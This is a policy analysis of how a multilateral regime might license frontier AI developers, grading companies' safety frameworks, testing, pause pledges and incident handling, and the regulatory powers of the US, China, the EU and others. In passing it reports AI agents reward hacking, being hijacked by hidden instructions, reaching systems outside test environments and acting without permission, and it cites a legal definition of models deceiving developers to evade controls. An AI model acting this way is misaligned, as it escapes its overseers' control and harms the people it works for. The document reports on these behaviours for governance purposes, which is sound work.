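Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Such a panel might grade every company harshly, but its views probably have little effect on the ranking, which matters more for licensing. The reviewers' concerns should most affect grades in the "existential safety" domain, which covers plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Only Z.ai and Alibaba change places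 when the companies are ranked by their average letter grade in the other five domains.

A second objection is that the index rewards disclosure. The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and can't verify what companies report. The four companies that ignored its survey are all among the bottom five. Chinese developers may be at a particular disadvantage, because they report to regulators more than to the public. But the institute found no binding national rule in China requiring tests for frontier risks, so there is little reason to assume private filings contain the missing results.

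Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes open models, whose business users choose the safety controls that suit them. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair argument about controls on use, but it doesn't explain why Mistral published no dangerous-capability results for Mistral Large 3. A developer can test an open model before releasing it, as OpenAI did when it tested its open-weight model for misuse.

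The index also leaves out 15 of the 24 candidates for a license, including Moonshot, Microsoft, Amazon, ByteDance and Tencent. The institute chose companies partly from a public ranking of models in April 2026 and partly to represent three continents. Moonshot is the most awkward omission because its model now scores far higher than xAI's.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, produces a narrower rating. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. On each criterion, 0 percent means the framework doesn't mention the practice and 100 percent means exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18.

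The order is the same as in the index except that Meta and Google trade places. This is weaker confirmation than it looks because the institute took its indicators for the frameworks domain from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the scoring. SaferAI also rates documents, so its ratings can't resolve the complaint about disclosure.

A rating based on how models behave is better suited to that. In late 2026, the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs 17 benchmarks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports large differences in reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for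 Grok 4.7. Open models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

These results fit the index's assessments of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Google's results are mixed. Its smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash hacked rewards 62.8 percent of the time, but Gemini 4 Carbon was among the hardest models to hijack with instructions hidden in a document or web page. Attackers allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time. Good behavior in these tests doesn't show that a developer would stop a dangerous project, so the tracker can only supplement a review of the company.

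### What developers test and who checks the tests

A dangerous-capability test is meant to measure the most a model can do. The developer typically takes a version trained without the usual refusals, gives it tools and plenty of computing time, and sets it tasks related to a threat. The developer then compares the results with those of human experts or earlier models and decides whether the model has crossed a limit in its framework. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. Twelve scientists with doctorates had answered the same questions, and a score of 36.4 percent was enough to beat four-fifths of them.

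In the first half of 2026, the leading companies reached different decisions about their models:

- Anthropic couldn't be confident that Opus 4.7 was unable to help with known biological or chemical weapons, so it applied its stronger safeguards.
- OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High", its second-highest level, in biology and cybersecurity.
- Google judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its critical levels, though the model had reached an early-warning threshold in cybersecurity.
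- Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them.

AI developers set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's compliance framework uses a figure of more than 50 deaths, close to the one in California's law. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. A licensing authority would have to set a common threshold before it could enforce a duty to stop.

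xAI published test scores for Grok 4.1 in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and deception, but assigned no risk level and reported nothing on whether the model could automate AI research. Z.ai published a cybersecurity score for GLM-5 as a measure of skill, without assessing the risk. The institute found no dangerous-capability results at all for the flagships of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. It also found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of its flagship to see how much more harm people could do with the model than without it.

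Outside testing varied just as widely. OpenAI had at least five organizations test GPT-5.5, including the American and British government institutes, and gave some testers access for two to three weeks. Google and Meta also hired several testers. Anthropic, which ranked first in the index overall, named only the British institute as an outside tester of Opus 4.7. Z.ai said in the survey that it had commissioned no outside tests.

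These testers were often not fully independent. OpenAI offers to pay its testers and has the final say over what its system cards report about their work. Google also pays its testers and writes the public summaries itself. Both companies say payment doesn't depend on the findings. Two or three weeks is also a short time to look for unexpected capabilities.

An audit would go further by checking whether the developer's own tests were sound and whether it followed its framework. The institute looked for an independent review of safety evaluations at all nine companies and found none. Illinois' SB 315 requires a yearly audit by someone who has no financial interest in the developer, receives unredacted documents and states whether the developer substantially complied with its duties. The first audit is not due until 2028. Six American companies have promised outside assessments in the voluntary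 White House accord, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* explains. Those assessments won't meet the high bar until someone has carried them out.

### Signing and keeping promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires risk assessments, outside evaluation and incident reports for the most capable models.

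| Developer | Seoul commitments | Safety framework by June 2026 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Published | Declined |
| xAI | Signed | Published | Safety and security chapter only |
| Z.ai | Signed | Not published | No public position |
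| Mistral | Signed | Not published | Signed |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Not published | No public position |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not published | No public position |

Of the other candidates, Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and Naver also signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks. The Technology Innovation Institute signed too, but it is unconfirmed whether it has published a framework. Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere have signed the European code.

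Mistral signed both documents and has the lowest score in the index. Meta refused to sign the European code but ranked fourth in the index, and it has a published framework and a detailed report on Muse Spark. An authority that treated the code as proof of good practice would favor Mistral over Meta, although the available evidence seems to favor Meta. By June 2026, Mistral and Z.ai were 16 months late with the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

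Compliance with the European code is harder to judge because developers send the main reports to the European Commission's AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only in some cases. Mistral may have submitted more than it has published. Its failure to keep its Seoul commitment is clearer, because it promised to publish a framework and has not done so.

Most of the evidence that companies implement their published frameworks comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic and Meta, for example, told the institute that they had fully implemented most of the measures in theirs. An individual's signature is even weaker evidence. Z.ai's chief executive signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, but the company still has no framework. No leader of the other eight companies signed the statement.

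### Weaker promises to pause

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of safety frameworks. Under these conditions, a company would stop if a model gained a dangerous capability before the company had the safeguards to manage it. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges of this kind.

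In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Whether it considers a pause now depends partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework similarly lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's change drew the most criticism because its pledge had been the best known. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

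The companies have a serious argument for these changes. If the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world could become less safe. But when every company's promise depends on what its competitors do, no company has to stop first. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option of a coordinated slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The institute found that these statements left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

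A multilateral license could solve part of this problem, since the duty to stop would apply to all license holders at once. It would not bind developers outside the regime, so companies would probably keep asking for an exception that lets them match those developers. An authority that granted this exception would write the same weak pledges into law.

A duty to stop also needs someone to carry it out, and no arrangement at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Anthropic would bind the company if it changed its mind. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews risks. Reviewers found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and xAI's names no decision-making authority at all. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but the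 company can rewrite the policy the officer applies.

### Incidents as a bar to entry

If a licensing authority automatically refused any applicant whose models had caused a serious incident, it would exclude OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four highest-scoring companies in the index. Models from all four reportedly reached systems outside their test environments in 2026. Developers that had no such incident, or had one but did not detect it, would remain eligible.

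Operators of American nuclear reactors routinely report equipment failures and safety problems to the regulator, and they don't lose their licenses for reporting them. The regulator looks at how serious the problem was, how the operator responded and whether it had happened before. The same criteria would work for AI developers.

OpenAI's autumn training pause and its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra show that the company was able to stop, at some commercial cost. But it cut its models off from the internet only during the pause, and a developer with better controls might have done so before training began. A licensing authority could fairly count the pause in OpenAI's favor and the earlier lack of isolation against it. Anthropic's delay to January is a different kind of evidence, because the company says no security incident prompted it.

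The institute's reviewers cited an incident in which one of Alibaba's AI agents acted without permission, but they also credited the company with handling it properly. A second incident with the same cause would be much stronger grounds for refusing a license, because it would suggest that the fix hadn't worked.

Existing laws may not bring all such cases to light. California and New York define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

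- a breach of model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A model that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer might fall outside all four. A license would need a broader definition that includes unauthorized access to outside systems.

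Reporting deadlines also differ. California allows 15 days for most reports and New York will allow 72 hours, although both require notice within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Company policies are looser. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, though California's law has applied to it since January. Google says it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmanaged risk to public safety. The institute found no notification policy at xAI or Mistral.

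### Whether disclosure should help an applicant

Meta reported that Muse Spark, without safeguards, was high risk in chemistry and biology, while DeepSeek published nothing comparable about V4. If a licensing authority judged applicants by the worst published finding about them, Meta would look more dangerous than DeepSeek, and companies would have a reason to test and publish less.

Disclosure should count in an applicant's favor, but what the applicant discloses should determine the conditions of the license. An honest report of a dangerous capability might lead to stricter safeguards or a smaller group of users. Hiding the same result should be grounds for refusal. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty, because regulators value the information more.

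A company shouldn't be able to make a reckless release acceptable by describing it well. Publication can also help attackers, for example if a report explains exactly which questions get past a biological safeguard. Developers should therefore give the authority their full results and the public a summary. A Chinese or European developer that prefers to deal with regulators could then qualify without publishing as much as Anthropic does. The low bar is stricter on this point because it relies on evidence that outsiders can see.

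### Verdicts on safety practice

The evidence on frameworks and test results dates from June 2026, and the flagship models have changed since. The five American companies pass the low bar on the assumption that they also published results for their current flagships. This is reasonable because California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but it is unconfirmed for each model. xAI passes only because the low bar doesn't specify which dangers the results must cover. If it required results on automated AI research, Grok 4.1's results would have fallen short.

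No company in the index passes the high bar. None had an independent audit of its safety evaluations by June, and none has a binding duty to stop at stated limits. "Cannot be told" means that a developer's framework or current test results are unconfirmed. It is not a judgment of how careful the developer is.

| Developer | Low bar (published framework and test results) | High bar (also an independent audit and a binding duty to stop) | Main reason |
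|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pass | Fail | Detailed framework and results; pause now depends partly on competitors |
| OpenAI | Pass | Fail | Broadest testing; leadership can override the safety committee |
| Google | Pass | Fail | Framework and results published; unclear who can halt a release |
| Meta | Pass | Fail | Framework and results published; board has no power over deployment |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Pass | Fail | Thin results; no body with clear authority to stop |
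| Z.ai, Mistral | Fail | Fail | Signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by June |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Fail | Fail | No published framework by June |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Naver | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Frameworks published; results for current models unconfirmed |
| Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Outside the index; frameworks and results unconfirmed |
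| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NTT, Preferred Networks | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Outside the index; frameworks and results unconfirmed |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, Sarvam AI | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Outside the index; frameworks and results unconfirmed |

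## A home state that complies

A multilateral regime has to judge a developer's home country as well as the developer, because the reliability of a license depends on the government that issues it and, if necessary, revokes it. A developer can't choose its country's laws the way it can choose to rent more chips, guard its weights better or publish its test results.

### What a state would have to do

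A state that wants its developers to qualify needs a law that gives some public body power over them. Existing laws seldom grant enough power. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from the Biden years, concludes that an American regime for licensing chips, training and release would almost certainly need new legislation. Export controls, which the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026, could provide some of the necessary power. But they generally don't cover published software, so a developer could escape them by publishing its model's weights.

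The state then needs people who can apply the law. In January 2014, the American aviation regulator downgraded India's safety rating because India's regulator didn't meet international standards, partly because it lacked qualified inspectors. Indian airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until April 2015, even though the rating didn't assess the airlines. An AI regulator would probably find hiring even harder, since few experts in testing AI models work in government.

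Officials must also be willing to act against firms that employ their citizens, pay taxes and in some cases supply the army. To meet the high bar, the state must also let outsiders check that all this happens. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how slowly states accepted such checks in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted its model agreement on nuclear inspections only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for much of the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections for biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield would limit data center inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors could check randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring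 equipment.

### Certifying states instead of firms

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international body that would never license a developer. It would judge countries, in these steps:

1. A group of states sets up an International AI Organization and agrees on minimum standards for regulating developers.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the firms.
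3. The organization examines the state's rules and how well the state enforces them, then certifies the whole jurisdiction or refuses to.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting specialized chips to those states.
5. After some lead time, the organization makes these trade bans a condition of certification.

The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which usually erode because each country would rather leave enforcement to others. A country that stopped enforcing the bans would lose its certification and become subject to them itself. States would therefore have to act together to abandon the regime.

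The plan has precedents in aviation, shipping and banking. In banking, the Financial Action Task Force reviews countries' rules against money laundering and publishes lists of the countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere then treat business with them as risky. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think that a few major players could start the plan and let the trade rules draw in the rest. The plan would not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

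Domestic regulators would deal with the firms, so a government wouldn't have to show its leading developers' secrets to foreign inspectors. States without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor their firms for them. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), recommends a more intrusive system, in which an international network of government safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance. The network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A government protective of its developers would find certification much easier to accept, because the state would keep the power to stop a training run.

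The import ban is the weak point. A car part designed with the help of an American chatbot has American AI in its supply chain, and the same is increasingly true of almost everything else. If the United States stayed outside, the members would have to ban a very large share of its exports or make exceptions to the rule. Customs officers also couldn't tell from a part which model its engineers had used. The threat of a ban is credible against a small country with one AI exporter, but much less credible against the two countries where nearly all frontier developers are based.

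### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan relies on chips, which are easier to count than goods made with AI. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that lack IAEA safeguards. An International AI Agency would set the safeguards for AI. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

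To comply, a state would need the kind of domestic regime that Belfield expects today's reporting duties to develop into. Developers would submit risk assessments before large training runs, and might eventually need a regulator's approval for each run. The state would set security standards, require usage reports from the largest data centers and decide whether high-risk models could be released.

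The agreement itself would grow in four phases:

- **Registry.** Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report each transfer. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
- **Chain of custody.** If a chip goes missing, its last registered holder answers for it. Auditors make random visits.
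- **Hardware features.** A chip could prove its location by how quickly it answers a coded signal. Other features could stop buyers from linking chips into large clusters, or shut down chips that a seller no longer approves.
- **Conditional supply.** Members withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency or fail its checks.

Advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a state couldn't easily stockpile enough of them to ignore the rules. The supply chain also runs through very few countries, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argues that these countries would have no reason to supply a "compute haven" (a state that attracted developers by not regulating them), because the haven would undercut their security and industries.

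Belfield raises three objections to his own proposal. The agreement would reward smugglers and anyone who found a way to train with fewer chips. Large importers without strong AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent being put in a lower class. China might see the agreement as another hostile act, though he replies that it would at least offer China a way to regain access, which export controls don't.

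He answered that most assessments found smuggling relatively small, but Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power smuggled into China is equal to more than half of the country's legal stock. China also gets computing power from Huawei's chips, which no agreement among its rivals could cut off.

Withholding chips puts pressure on countries that import them, but the United States designs most of them. In theory, Taiwan could refuse to make American chips and the Netherlands could refuse to sell the machines for making them, but Taiwan depends on American military support. The agreement could therefore force compliance from the Emirates or India far more easily than from the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

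### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The United States came close to running a chip regime of this kind by itself. In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy practically none. Each remaining country, including India and the United Arab Emirates, could buy up to about 50,000 H100-equivalents in total through 2027.

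Countries in the middle group could double their cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Data-center operators could exceed the national cap if they met American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting. The rule also required an export license for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but exempted published weights.

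Companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule burdened American companies and had demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status. The government that had drawn up the list was now complaining about it, and Belfield's warning about resentment had come true before the caps took effect.

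Under the rule, a state's treatment depended on whether it was an ally and whether its data centers would keep chips safe, but not on whether it regulated its own developers. Canada and Japan were in the top group even though neither had a binding law on frontier models, so the rule would be a poor guide to which states deserve to grant licenses. It did show that a government can get security commitments by offering access to chips, since both the higher caps and the operators' exemptions depended on those commitments.

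### The United States

American developers owe most of their legal duties to individual states. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services both incident reports and summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The New York and Illinois laws will add to these duties over the next two years.

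The California law is enough for the low bar, because it gives a public body a legal right to safety information. SB 53 doesn't limit its duties to companies with headquarters in California, so the United States passes as a whole, even though SpaceX is based in Texas and Microsoft and Amazon in Washington State. But this depends mainly on one state's law. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force won against SB 53, or if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the country could fail the low bar even if its developers didn't change their behavior.

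The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord may improve what companies do, but no court can enforce it, and it gives no public body the power to demand anything of them.

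At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. He also called AI almost completely good, but said it had some bad elements that needed watching.

The Congress that meets in January may disagree with him. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her version would override only less strict state laws. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models, which would be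 closer to the high bar.

Trump could veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and on these figures the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Under the Senate's usual rules, they would need four Republicans to bring a bill to a vote. Disclosure rules have a fair chance of attracting those four. A licensing law would be much harder to pass before the next presidential election.

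The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the government can stop a release, but those powers cover access by foreigners. They would largely not apply to a developer that trained a dangerous model in Texas and used it only there. The United States fails the high bar in any case, because its president rejects international regulation and the country has accepted no outside verification.

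### China

Chinese developers need something close to a license before they offer a chatbot to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads the system. Inspectors can require a company to explain its training data and algorithms, and the regulator can keep an unregistered service off the market. By 2025 the regulator had registered hundreds of services.

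The assessment deals mostly with the content a model produces. The national technical standard lists 31 risks, such as content that undermines the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy, and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It was written for services offered to the public, so it has little to do with whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. The Future of Life Institute found that no binding national rule covers these dangers, although a voluntary framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025 discusses both.

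The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A developer could train a very dangerous model and use it for its own research without registering anything, even though a frontier license is meant to control such activity.

China still passes the low bar, which requires only a binding law that lets a public body demand safety information. It would probably fail if the bar specified information about catastrophic risks. China also meets half of the high bar, because its regulator can refuse a launch, but it fails the other half because it has not accepted outside verification.

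### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety but have not agreed on any rules for developers. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

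In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common methods would help a future licensing regime, since regulators can't recognize each other's results if their tests measure different things. But exchanging methods doesn't oblige either country to run the tests or share the results.

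VOA (2026) reported that the incident channel was not yet working days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, and that officials still relied on direct contact between senior figures. On November 19, the day of the meeting, the Brazilian magazine Veja wrote in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* that the two sides would settle the details in the coming days, but it gave no date. It is unconfirmed whether the channel has started working since.

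The one new result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put this in a written statement. According to Chinese state media, Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

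None of the reported outcomes commits China to slowing down its developers or admitting inspectors, and Trump has ruled out rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the countries also remain at odds over chips. A hotline could stop an AI accident from turning into a military crisis, but it would not show that either country supervises its developers well.

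### The European Union and South Korea

Outside the United States and China, binding rules are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidelines and strategies of places without a frontier developer as of July 30. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identifies were in binding law. Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the European Union and South Korea had economy-wide legal duties in force requiring companies that provide general-purpose models to assess those models' risks.

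The EU has the strongest powers of any jurisdiction tested here. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

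It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has used any of these powers in their first four months. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who considers European enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile after repeated delays to the Act. They also point out that the most detailed safety duties are in the voluntary code of practice, and that a recent amendment removed the Commission's power to extend the code to all developers. The Act still applies to a developer that declines to sign the code, such as Meta, but its requirements are more open to dispute.

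The Commission's powers cover every developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based. This makes the Commission a second regulator for American firms, though it can only keep a model out of Europe and can't stop a training run in Texas. The Commission is Mistral's home regulator. The EU meets the low bar and half of the high one, since the Commission can block a release.

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must assess and manage the models' risks and report the results to the science ministry, which can inspect companies and order them to end violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. According to Schwab and colleagues, no developer based in any of their twenty jurisdictions had trained a model with that much compute,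 so the risk duties may not yet apply to any Korean company. South Korea passes the low bar because the law is in force and gives the ministry a right to information, but the ministry's powers are untested.

### States that rely on guidance

The United Kingdom has some of the world's best AI testers. In ten test runs, its AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But no law requires companies to submit to testing, so the institute depends on their cooperation. Schwab and colleagues found the same weakness almost everywhere in their sample, where governments had set up bodies to evaluate models without giving those bodies power to act on the results.

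In late 2024, the British government was preparing a bill on frontier AI. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the bill could become a model for other countries. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no such bill. Britain therefore fails the low bar, although it organized the first AI safety summit.

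Schwab and colleagues found Japanese guidance in all four areas they studied, from risk assessment to incident reporting, but nothing binding. Under Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act, companies are expected to cooperate with the government but face no penalties if they don't. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, which left Cohere subject mainly to a voluntary code. India chose voluntary guidelines in November 2025.

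The Emirates are harder to judge. Schwab and colleagues found policy papers and guidance but no binding duty on developers to assess risks. They excluded national-security rules, which governments often keep secret. The Emirati state could no doubt get any information it wanted from its developers, since the Technology Innovation Institute is a government research center and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI was founded with public money. But the low bar requires a law, and outsiders would have particular reason to want one where the regulator and the developer answer to the same rulers.

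None of these states has broken a promise. A state without a frontier developer gains little from writing a licensing law, and its government may worry that strict rules would drive away the few companies it has. Those incentives could change quickly if other countries began to refuse chips or licenses to states without a regulator.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Several of these states have signed a different kind of agreement with the United States, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which the State Department announced on November 15, 2026. VOA lists the ten signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025.

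The signatories agree to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the AI industry depends on. They also promise coordinated action against economic coercion. Asked about the agreement the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

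The supply-chain declaration, as VOA describes it, deals with protecting the industry from outsiders and has no provision for testing models or supervising the companies that build them. Of the eight signatories that Schwab and colleagues studied, only South Korea legally required developers to assess their models' risks.

The group could still provide part of the Secure Chips Agreement, because Belfield's first two phases require cooperation against smuggling. Three of the five countries at the center of the chip supply chain signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands did not. Without them, the group lacks the most important chip factories and the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Members would also have to be ready to apply the controls to one another. Belfield expected the Emirates to resent such an agreement, but they are members of this one.

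### A firm spread over several states

Suppose an American developer employs researchers in London and trains its next model in a data center in Abu Dhabi. Testers in London find that the model can help design a pathogen, and the company continues training it. The American authorities can summon the company's executives but can't enter the data center. The Emirati government can cut off the electricity but may never learn of the test. No British law entitles the government to the test result.

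Under jurisdictional certification, even though the company's home state was certified, other members might have to ban products that contain the model because it would come partly from an uncertified state. The Secure Chips Agreement would prevent the problem earlier, because the chips would not have gone to Abu Dhabi until the Emirates had rules and inspectors. It would do less about the test result in London, since a small team needs few chips.

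Aviation treaties offer a workable way to divide responsibility. The country where an airline registers its aircraft is normally responsible for their safety, but it can transfer specified duties to the country where the operator is based. For AI, the home state could be responsible for the company's decisions and the host state for the site, and a written agreement could set out who may stop a run. Caputo and colleagues recommend something similar for the United Kingdom. Its regulator would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, but keep the power to act directly in an emergency against systems with "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country.

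An AI company could also move its headquarters to a country whose rules suit it if the license depended only on its legal seat. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly for their rules or taxes. Regulators should therefore consider where the company's leaders and main research teams work. In shipping, ports also inspect foreign vessels whatever flag they fly. The EU's power over any model sold in Europe works in much the same way, and it gives some protection even when the home state is lax.

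### A careful firm in a state that refuses to join

The other hard case is a developer that meets every requirement but is based in a country that stays outside the system. It gets no license under either design. This is more than a marginal injustice because it could exclude Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index. Both are based in the United States, whose president opposes international regulation.

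There are still good reasons to refuse such a developer. Its government could order it to hand over its weights or drop a safeguard, and no foreign authority could prevent this. Its good conduct also depends on its current managers, and no regulator would hold the company to their commitments after a takeover or a change of strategy. If careful firms could qualify without their governments, those governments would also have less reason to join.

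The case for an exception is that a developer refused a license would keep working at the frontier without inspections, and regulators would lose oversight of the company most willing to be inspected. India's airlines were in a similar position in 2014, but they were a small part of world aviation, and the Indian government gave in and hired inspectors. A regime that excluded every American developer would have almost no frontier developers left to regulate.

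A reasonable compromise would be to give the company a temporary, narrower permission, for example to sell a tested model in member states, if it accepts inspections by contract. The permission would lapse if the company's government interfered or still had not joined after a fixed period. This works for releases, because a member state controls its own market, but not for training, which takes place where the inspectors have no legal right to be. The home-state criterion is therefore much harder to waive for a training license than for a release license.

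### Verdicts on states

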